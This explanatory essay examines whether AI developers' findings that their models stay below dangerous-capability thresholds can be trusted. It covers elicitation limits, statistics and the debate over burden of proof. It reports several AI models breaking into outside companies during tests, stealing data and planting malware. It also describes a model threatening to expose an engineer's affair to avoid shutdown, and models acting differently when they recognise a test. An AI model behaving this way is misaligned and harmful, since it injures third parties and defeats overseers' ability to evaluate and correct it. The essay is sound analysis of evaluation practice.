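# Can outsiders trust an AI developer's finding that its model is not dangerous?

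## How a developer concludes that a threshold was not crossed

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The company compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that names levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards each level requires. When the model comes out, the company publishes a system card (some companies call it a "model card" or "model report"), which describes the tests and the company's conclusions.

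Developers very often conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. This null result matters a lot because it lets the company release the model without the safeguards that crossing the threshold would have triggered. People outside the company can rarely repeat the tests and have to rely on the system card, so their reasons for believing or doubting a null result mostly depend on how the company got from test scores to that conclusion.

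### The High and Critical levels

Several developers have safety frameworks, each with its own labels. The example here is version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It covers three areas, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The concern in each is "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to such harm. It reaches Critical when it opens a new kind of route, one with no ready precedent. In paraphrase, the thresholds for each area are:

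| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to lab equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or invents and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
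| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for months |

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. The exception is High in self-improvement, which requires only tighter security. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

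Version 2 appears to be the latest version OpenAI has published, but a new one is on the way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was doing so because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and because another model, Astra, looked as if it might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still used version 2's wording of the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under California's AI transparency law. When that document came out in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

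### From a test to a sentence: the case of o3

These thresholds are defined by what people, or the model itself, could do in the world, not by test scores. Nobody can check that directly without coming close to doing the harm, so a developer has to rely on indirect evidence. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the first card issued under version 2, sets out nearly every step of this process, though both models and many of the tests are long out of date. Cybersecurity is the easiest area to follow.

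OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what holds them back today. Cyberattacks currently need skilled people at many points. The worry behind the High threshold in cybersecurity is that a model that could take over their work would let attackers run far more attacks.

Developers next use proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity itself. OpenAI gave o3 more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, which it rated as high-school, collegiate or professional level. In each, the model had to exploit a vulnerable program to recover a hidden string of text. OpenAI also built two practice networks. The larger imitated a small online retailer, and the model had to chain several known weaknesses to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. The smaller, which OpenAI deliberately made easier, had only two machines and a short attack path.

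A rule-out test is an easy task chosen because failing it should show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, a model that cannot get through a simple practice network presumably cannot run a whole operation against a hardened one. This inference holds only if the task is easier than causing the harm it stands for, and if the model failed because it lacked the ability.

The second condition is why developers work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. They can use better prompts, more attempts, extra training, and a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions for acting over many steps. OpenAI gave o3 a Linux system with the usual attack tools and a scaffold for running commands. It counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. On the practice networks, it also tried giving the model a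 rough plan, and then part of the code for a solution. Some of the runs used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse, because a refusal shows little about what a model can do. OpenAI also tested checkpoints, versions saved at different points in training, and finished with an automated round of tests on the versions it was about to launch.

With 12 attempts per task, o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. On the practice networks, it never succeeded unaided or with hints, but it did well when given the solution code. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, ran its own challenges, and o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

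OpenAI judges scores against what it calls indicative thresholds, levels of performance fixed beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. In one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model predicts how well altered virus shells will package their contents, a stand-in for some of the skills involved in designing a dangerous virus. Astra scored 0.528, below the indicative threshold of 0.600 for Critical. OpenAI calls that threshold preliminary and bases it on advice from its own and outside experts. The o3 card is looser. OpenAI writes there that o3 did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but does not explain in words why 59% was insufficient. It seems to have based its conclusion mostly on the practice networks.

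Under the OpenAI framework, staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or testing by outsiders. The framework calls this decision a "holistic judgment", so no score determines it alone. The group makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. All the decision-makers work for OpenAI or sit on its board, though outside experts may contribute if the group asks them to.

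The last step is to publish the finding. According to the card, the advisory group found that the two models "do not reach the High threshold" in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in self-improvement. For self-improvement, OpenAI reasoned that the models did well on short, well-specified coding tasks and poorly on open-ended ones. o3 had near-perfect scores on OpenAI's own coding interview questions, a test that OpenAI described as saturated, meaning that models now score too high on it to be compared. But o3 reproduced only 44% of a set of real code changes by OpenAI staff, and scored 18% on replicating published AI research. The models came closest to High in biology, where OpenAI described them as "on the cusp", and whether their scores fit the rating is open to dispute. Since no area was rated High, the framework did not require a Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI has to show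 that its protections are good enough. OpenAI still added some protections, including a monitor that blocks dangerous answers about biology.

### Why a score is a floor

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the model may have misread the instructions, used the wrong tool, refused, or run out of time. A test score is therefore normally a lower bound on what the model can do. To claim that the model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound, with some reason to think that nobody will get better performance than that from the model, however hard they try.

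OpenAI openly accepts that its tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Its framework calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. In the o3 card, OpenAI warns that better prompts, more training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behavior that its tests missed. The card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, also describes the evaluations as a lower bound, and the Astra card repeats the warning almost word for word. OpenAI writes in the framework that its assessments take this uncertainty into account, but it does not say there how large an allowance it makes.

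A model's test score can be well below what the model is capable of. On one test in the o3 card, o4-mini lost points because it did not follow the format for submitting answers, and OpenAI thought that more elicitation might have raised its score. Refusals can matter even more. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well under the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice. Time limits matter too. When OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance, its first working attack took 29 hours, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure.

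Scores can also be too high. A model that can browse the web may look up the answer, and a model may have seen the test material in training. OpenAI suspects that this inflated Astra's perfect score on one public test of exploit-writing. A score is therefore usually, but not always, a lower bound on what the model can do. The exceptions do little to reassure someone worried about a null result, because an inflated score makes a null result less likely.

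### Three illustrative calculations

How much a null result should reassure anyone depends heavily on how often the tests would have caught a dangerous model. The starting figures in these calculations are invented.

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that a new model is over the threshold, and that the tests give a false alarm for 10% of the models that are under it. Imagine 1,000 such models: 200 are dangerous, 800 are not, and 720 of those 800 pass. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, then 20 dangerous ones pass as well. A model that has passed therefore has a 20 in 740 chance of being dangerous, or about 3%. Now suppose that poor elicitation cuts the catch rate to 40%. Then 120 dangerous models pass, and the chance is 120 in 840, about 14%. In general, with a prior chance $p$, a catch rate $c$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the chance that remains after a null result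 is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

If the catch rate is no better than the false-alarm rate, the answer is just $p$, and we have learned nothing from the test. The developer would publish the same sentence in all these cases. OpenAI's framework does call for evaluations with "high recall", the technical term for a high catch rate. But the o3 card doesn't include an estimate of the catch rate, and it would be hard to make one, because in 2025 OpenAI had no models that it knew were over a threshold and could have tried the tests on.

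The second calculation accounts for luck. Suppose a model tries a dangerous task 20 times, independently, and fails every time. The highest true success rate $q$ consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-q)^{20} = 0.05$, which gives $q \approx 0.14$. A model that succeeds about one time in seven would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time.

Third, if the true rate is as high as 14%, a malicious user who tries ten times has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-(1-0.14)^{10}$). A test of reasonable size can therefore miss an ability that may be quite dependable for a user who can keep trying.

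The same arithmetic applies to the o3 tests. OpenAI ran 30 trials on the retailer network and 16 on the smaller one in each set-up. The model never succeeded unaided, so its true unaided success rates could be as high as about 10% and 17%. The card calculates error margins by repeatedly resampling the attempts that took place. If every attempt failed, every resample contains only failures, so the margin shrinks to zero. OpenAI notes in the card that this method can make margins too narrow when success rates are close to 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

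These figures can also overstate the danger. Attempts on the same task are often not independent. If a model lacks a necessary piece of knowledge, it will fail every time, and 14% is then far too high. Repeated attempts are also easier in hacking than in biology, where each one may take weeks of laboratory work and increase the attacker's risk of being caught. On the other hand, the 14% allows only for bad luck under the conditions of the test. Someone else could get a higher success rate from the model with a better scaffold or further training.

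### What "not crossed" can mean

A developer with no positive proof of danger could be in any of three positions, and they call for different degrees of trust.

The strongest finding is that the model is **shown to be under** the threshold. This requires an upper bound on what the model can do. Testers must make a serious effort, give the model every advantage, and leave a margin for what others might add later, and the model must still fail at tasks clearly easier than causing the harm in question. This was fairly easy to show with weak models. OpenAI wrote in its framework that, until then, its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

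A weaker position is that the model is **not shown to be over**, meaning only that its test scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. Under version 2, low scores on the automated tests can be enough for the advisory group to conclude, without investigating further, that the model lacks High or Critical capability. That conclusion infers a lack of capability from the absence of high scores. The inference may be justified when the tests are strong, but a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether it is. The o3 cyber finding seems to fall between the two positions. The model failed even the deliberately easy network, which is real evidence of a limit, but the result comes from 16 tries per set-up with one kind of scaffold.

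The remaining position is that the developer **cannot rule out** that the model is over the threshold. The clearest case is Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company was pausing some of the work on Astra as a result. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Sometimes a developer applies the stronger safeguards without concluding that the model meets the threshold, which is a precautionary rating. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology on this basis. Astra scored above the line on three of the four relevant tests, and OpenAI writes that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

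The choice between "not shown to be over" and "cannot rule out" often depends more on the burden of proof than on the evidence. The model from the first calculation passed weak tests and still has a 14% chance of being dangerous. A developer that requires proof of danger can report that this model has not crossed the threshold, while a developer that requires proof of safety would have to treat it, on the same scores, as though it had.

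## Three views of developers' reassuring findings

Two readers can agree on every score in a system card and still disagree about whether the developer should have concluded that the model is not dangerous. Most of the public argument comes from three groups. Critics who rate AI risk high think developers conclude too easily that their models are not dangerous. Developers defend their procedures as careful enough for the models they have released. A third group thinks the dangers of AI are overstated and distrusts alarming findings more than reassuring ones.

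### The critics

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, concluded that recent reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly do not support the companies' claims that their models lack dangerous capabilities. The scores often looked high, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and his main complaint was that the companies usually didn't explain why such scores pointed to safety or what score would have changed their minds. He also thought that the companies' tests brought out less of the models' ability than they could have, and that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much less. Other developers disclosed even less. Meta, for instance, reported testing its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but published no results.

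Stein-Perlman thought part of this would be easy to fix, since a company that has reached a conclusion can presumably write down its reasoning. Improving elicitation and finding some way to hold companies to account would be harder.

He also doubted whether the tests mattered much. Stein-Perlman didn't expect companies to respond to the risks they found, as the usual case for testing assumes, by changing their safeguards or release decisions much in practice, partly because he considered their safety frameworks weak or at least vague. OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence against this, since the company slowed its work on the model in August 2026 because of test results it considered alarming. But when a company reports a null result, the release goes ahead as planned, and outsiders can't observe whether a worse result would have stopped it.

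Not all the critics think that the null results are wrong. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, called the evidence in its system card weak but thought that the model was very likely below the thresholds in question. He would have been much less sure with only the card to go on. His confidence came largely from other sources: the model probably wasn't a big jump from earlier ones, other organizations had measured its abilities, and he was willing to make some assumptions about how Anthropic had run its tests.

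Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took a similar view of the next model in the series. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic's decision to release it but thought that the process behind the decision was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for a stronger model. On this view, a good record so far is weak evidence for the method, because even a poor test would have classified the earlier models correctly if they were well below the thresholds.

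The critics' underlying worry is a conflict of interest. The company designs the test, runs it, decides what the scores mean and writes the report, and it can profit from the model only by using or selling it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies underestimate the risks because they don't test versions trained for dangerous tasks. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and Adler found little public evidence that it was doing so.

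Events in the summer of 2026 gave the critics more reason for distrust. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. According to Fortune (2026), a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Fortune argued that after each such disclosure, the public has to trust the company to disclose the next incident too, with no guarantee that it will.

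Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a similar argument from Alan Chan, a research fellow at the AI policy think tank GovAI. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Chan argued that the evaluations that companies publish before a release may not represent how those companies use their models. Companies sometimes run models internally with key safeguards switched off.

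Critics also argue that a mistaken finding of no danger could lead to harm that cannot be undone. OpenAI's own framework supports this concern, since a capability qualifies as a Tracked Category only if it threatens harm that people would feel immediately or could not feasibly remedy. Withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo such harm. The critics conclude that the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it created the risk and holds nearly all the evidence.

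### The developers

The developers' first defense is that they leave a safety margin. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. OpenAI similarly starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal finding.

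Google's alert thresholds are a real precaution, but they mostly allow for progress between full assessments, which is a different problem from the one the critics raise. They would also allow for some measurement error, but Google gives no general figure for the margin, and a test that missed half of a model's ability could easily be off by more than that.

Google does address the measurement problem elsewhere in the framework. It concedes that other people may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any outside group to try much harder than its own staff. That exception seems right, because a company trying to speed up its own research has every reason to get the most out of its model. It can also see whether the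 work is going faster, whereas it has no comparable experience to draw on for biological weapons.

Developers also argue that they combine several kinds of evidence, as OpenAI's advisory group does in its holistic judgment. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

Some judgment is unavoidable, because a fixed pass mark can't allow for misleadingly low or high scores. But a judgment is harder for outsiders to check than a score against a pass mark, because they need to see the developer's reasons. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic's judgment overrides its tests in one direction. A model can pass a test meant to show that it has reached a threshold and still be classified as below that threshold.

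Outside testers could in principle fill this gap. OpenAI has worked with them since GPT-4, and argues that they help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. Some run their own tests, while others review OpenAI's methods.

Outside testers depend on the developer, which decides who gets access and for how long. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6.

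Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. But it requires an outside review only in certain circumstances, and Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why a developer would ever not want one.

Another defense is that monitoring catches what tests miss. Google includes monitoring after release in its risk assessment, and OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations when needed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), answered a related argument by pointing to Anthropic's three break-ins. Claude models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during testing, and Anthropic noticed only when it searched its records.

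That example is weaker evidence about released models than it looks. As Gioino reports, those tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public versions, so they show little about how well that monitoring works. The better objection is that monitoring often detects harm only after it has begun. That may be enough for a wave of ordinary cyberattacks, which a company can interrupt by closing accounts, but it helps much less if a user needs the model's advice only once.

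Developers also have reasons for publishing less than their critics want. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize its results "to protect intellectual property or safety". The safety reason is valid, because a full account of what brings out a dangerous ability also shows readers how to bring it out.

Mowshowitz accepts the point in at least one case. Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on a task of making code run faster, and he wrote that in Anthropic's place he wasn't sure he would release the scaffold. Protecting intellectual property is a different reason, because it serves the company rather than the public. OpenAI lists both reasons together, and a reader who finds a gap in a report may not know which one explains it.

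Finally, frequent releases leave less time to study each model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, and therefore release them more often. It concluded that it needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still worked. This argument is about testing, but it also applies to reports, because a company that releases a model every few weeks can't run a months-long laboratory study on each. If its evidence can't keep up, however, the company could release models less often, although competition makes that difficult.

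### Those who think the dangers are overstated

The best-known statements of this view came after the UK AI Security Institute published a critique of "scheming" evaluations in July 2025. These evaluations test for signs that a model will secretly act against its users' wishes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) reported that the institute found many of them relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led researchers to exaggerate their conclusions. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the critique showed a flawed methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote that most scheming papers lack basic scientific rigor and interpret cherry-picked results.

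Sacks's main example was an Anthropic experiment in which a model responded to an engineer's plan to shut it down by threatening to expose his affair. In an interview with Transformer, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, described closing off the model's other options one at a time until the harmful one looked best. Sacks objected that it is easy to steer a model toward such a result.

This objection is reasonable when the claim is about what a model tends to do, because heavy steering undermines that kind of test. It doesn't apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, which require heavy steering. If a tester has to push a model very hard before it writes a working cyberattack, the model can still write one, and a determined attacker can push just as hard.

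Other parts of the criticism do carry over. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, and colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations, not only safety tests. They found that papers often fail to define what they are measuring, use weak scoring methods and claim more than their evidence warrants. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the whole field is "in disarray".

Researchers who run scheming tests replied that the criticisms don't apply to all such work, which the institute had acknowledged. The institute wanted better methods because it took the risks seriously. But even if the criticism is right, it doesn't support null results. A badly designed test can miss a dangerous ability as easily as exaggerate one, so anyone who thinks evaluation is in disarray should also doubt a developer's finding that its model is safe.

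In early 2026 the testing group Apollo Research reported that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo would need more time to reach a formal assessment. Krier replied that this wasn't very bad, because test set-ups share language that a model can easily recognize, and of course it will act differently in an artificial setting. That may be a less sinister explanation of the result, but it too implies that behavior in tests is a poor guide to behavior elsewhere.

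Other skeptics dispute the capability claims themselves. They regard the documents that accompany a new model as advertising, written mainly for customers and investors. Their best example is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had used a simulated version of the browser without some important defenses, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that have since been fixed. Without those bugs, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4% of the time.

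These details make the headline figure much less impressive, but the model could still be dangerous. An attacker who can try 50 times at a 4.4% success rate has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The break-ins that came to light that summer also count against the idea that dangerous cyber capability is mostly marketing, because the victims were real companies and nobody had asked the models to attack them. Skeptics could more defensibly argue that breaking into a company is still much less severe than the harm the thresholds are supposed to track.

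### Which way the incentives push

Critics and skeptics both accuse developers of distorting their findings for profit. Critics think developers understate dangerous abilities to avoid the cost of safeguards and delays, while skeptics think developers exaggerate these abilities because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful.

Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) looks at OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a widely used test of general knowledge when made to reason step by step, and compared this with rival models' scores obtained without the same help. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the same way as the rivals, the model scored 87.2%.

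Chan also discusses an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack. The study split the work into five stages and compared people who had the model with people who didn't. Experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages, and by Chan's account their combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI tested each stage separately and applied a standard correction for running several tests, which would lower a cutoff of a 5% chance of a false alarm to 1% for each stage. It then reported no significant effect. Chan thinks the correction was a mistake because the stages are parts of a single task.

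So OpenAI chose the method that gave the higher number when it was selling a model, and the method that gave the weaker result when it was testing for danger. The critics would expect this, but these are two examples from one company. Careful researchers also often use the same statistical correction, and Chan warns that misleading claims need not be deliberate.

Anthropic has provided stronger evidence that the incentive exists. When it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, one of its reasons was that the old version had created a perverse incentive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that crossing a higher threshold could have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Anthropic therefore conceded the critics' premise about itself, though it did not admit that any particular null result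 was wrong.

Developers sometimes publish findings that go against this incentive. OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives transparency toward the public and security researchers as the reason. A skeptic could call this advertising, but the slowdown in work on Astra set OpenAI back.

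Mowshowitz had expected little from Anthropic's regular risk reports but changed his mind after reading the one from August 2026. He found that it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. It is also hard to see why a company would advertise by admitting mistakes that outsiders could not have discovered.

The two incentives also conflict less than they seem to. A developer benefits both when people think its model is extremely capable and when the model stays below the particular threshold that triggers expensive safeguards. It can get both benefits by reporting that the model is close to a threshold but hasn't crossed it. Such a report may still be true, but a developer's willingness to talk about danger in general is therefore little reason to trust a specific null result.

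None of this establishes that developers put less effort into danger tests than into tests they use for marketing. Chan's examples concern how OpenAI analyzed and presented its results, not how hard it tried to get good performance. Measuring effort would require comparing the staff time, computing power and number of attempts that a company devoted to each kind of test, or giving its safety and product teams the same model and tasks. Outside testers have sometimes obtained much higher scores than a developer did from the same model, which shows that developers can miss a model's best performance but not that they try harder on marketing tests.

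Another approach is to check whether a model's dangerous abilities improve as much as related harmless ones. Mowshowitz noticed that Opus 4.6 had improved on a test of creative biology, scoring 60% against 52% for Opus 4.5 and 14% for human biologists with doctorates, while its results on the dangerous biology tests had barely changed. He found this suspicious, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as tests that were already nearly saturated or dangerous tasks that depend on different skills. For now, the claim that developers try less hard on danger tests seems plausible mainly because of their known motives.

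### Who has to prove what

The dispute over the burden of proof would exist even if every developer were honest. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), many safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe) assume that if a model doesn't show a capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it. Developers rely on this assumption whenever they conclude from low scores that a model is not dangerous. The critics want them to defend it for the particular model and tests.

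The clearest recent example is Anthropic's finding, in the Opus 4.6 system card, that the model had not reached its threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, confirms in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on this survey.

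Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic asking whether a replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 30% chance, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. In his view, a developer has to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, not just find it unlikely. Greenblatt had made a related point about Opus 4.5, where Anthropic's rule depended on what a majority of the surveyed staff thought. He argued that even if only a quarter of them believed the model could do the job, that would be substantial evidence that it could.

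There was also a problem with the count. At first, five of the 16 gave answers that pointed toward danger: two thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher in their field, and three thought it probably could after three months of improvements. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Mowshowitz wondered whether they had been reminded how much depended on their answers. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the episode, and several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their first ones. But a company that rechecks only the worrying answers will correct only the mistakes that make its model look more dangerous than it is.

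Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought that relying on the survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original framework. In his view, Anthropic would probably have had to pause development if it had kept to its early commitments. Anthropic called the case a "gray zone" and acknowledged that it couldn't cleanly rule out the capability.

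A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let $C$ be the cost of treating a safe model as dangerous, which includes delays and unnecessary safeguards. Let $L$ be the loss from treating a dangerous model as safe. If $p$ is the probability that the model is over the threshold, it makes sense to apply the safeguards when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, or in other words when

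$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Asking whether a model is more likely than not to be dangerous sets the cutoff at 50%, which is right only if missing a dangerous model is as bad as a false alarm. If missing one is 20 times as bad, the cutoff falls to about 5%. The model in the earlier illustration had a 3% chance of being dangerous after passing good tests and a 14% chance after passing weak ones, so under the 5% cutoff it could go ahead without the safeguards only if the tests were good.

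The skeptics' position is also coherent under this calculation. If someone thinks the chance of danger was only 1% before testing, rather than 20%, even the weak tests bring it down to about 0.7%, and better elicitation would hardly affect the decision. In that case, the disagreement is about how dangerous these models were likely to be before testing.

Developers have a fair reply to critics who demand proof beyond doubt that a model lacks a dangerous ability. No finite set of tests can provide that proof, so a company held to this standard would have to treat nearly every strong new model as dangerous, which has drawbacks. Google writes that its safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, balancing safety against innovation. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research.

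Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, adds that strict rules can backfire. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts", and he welcomed the regular risk reports and the move toward outside review. Together with Anthropic's admission about incentives, his criticism is an argument for lighter consequences, because a company may report more honestly that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so doesn't force it to stop work. The candor of the August 2026 report fits that idea, but lighter consequences also protect the public less once a model crosses the threshold.

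### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Much of it depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- **How much ability do the tests leave unshown?** The critics expect the gap to be large, and the developers' margins are of little use if it is.
- **Did the developer test the version it released, and could outsiders read the results in time?** A careful test of an earlier checkpoint may not apply to the final model.
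- **Do the published scores support the conclusion?** Stein-Perlman's charge is that they mostly don't, particularly in biology and cybersecurity.
- **Have developers changed their thresholds when models came close to them?** Mowshowitz expects them to do so whenever a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless.
- **How have past null results held up?** The critics would expect later tests or real incidents to overturn some of them, while the skeptics would expect models to cross thresholds without serious harm following.
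- **How much could a developer disclose without helping attackers?** If the answer is a great deal, security can't justify the present gaps in the reports.

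## Do weak tests hide what models can do?

The critics' first charge is under-elicitation, in which a developer tests a model badly, gets a low score and mistakes it for the model's limit. The concern is the gap between the developer's result and the best result that someone misusing the model could get. Nobody can measure that best result directly, but researchers can change one part of a test, such as the number of attempts or the software around the model, and see how much the result changes. Some results have barely changed, while one important result grew sevenfold.

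### Tools and scaffolds

The critics' standard example is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. On part of it, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the next model, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, and if the two used different time limits or scoring rules, part of the gap has nothing to do with how well each tester drew out the model's abilities. But Anthropic didn't explain the difference, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap to discount.

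In late 2024, METR tested an early checkpoint of OpenAI's o1 on multi-step computer tasks and got different results depending on the scaffold, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2024). With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 beat the best score METR had got from a public model with the simple one, and did about as well as people who had two hours for each task.

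Even after this work, METR judged that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, meaning that they came from errors such as misusing tools rather than from tasks beyond the model's ability. In a hypothetical case where a model passes 40 of 100 tasks and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious, its true score could be anywhere from 40% to 82%, depending on how many of the 42 it would have passed without those errors. METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, which made the errors harder to fix, and it declined to treat its result as an upper bound. It had also said that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the abilities of the earlier o1-preview.

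OpenAI's own hacking tests had a related problem. o1 solved 13% of the collegiate-level challenges, while o1-preview had solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the drop largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. If that is right, the lower score partly reflected how well o1 followed instructions, which an attacker might improve with clearer prompts. OpenAI's Low cybersecurity rating for o1 was probably still correct, since neither model solved more than 16% of the professional-level challenges.

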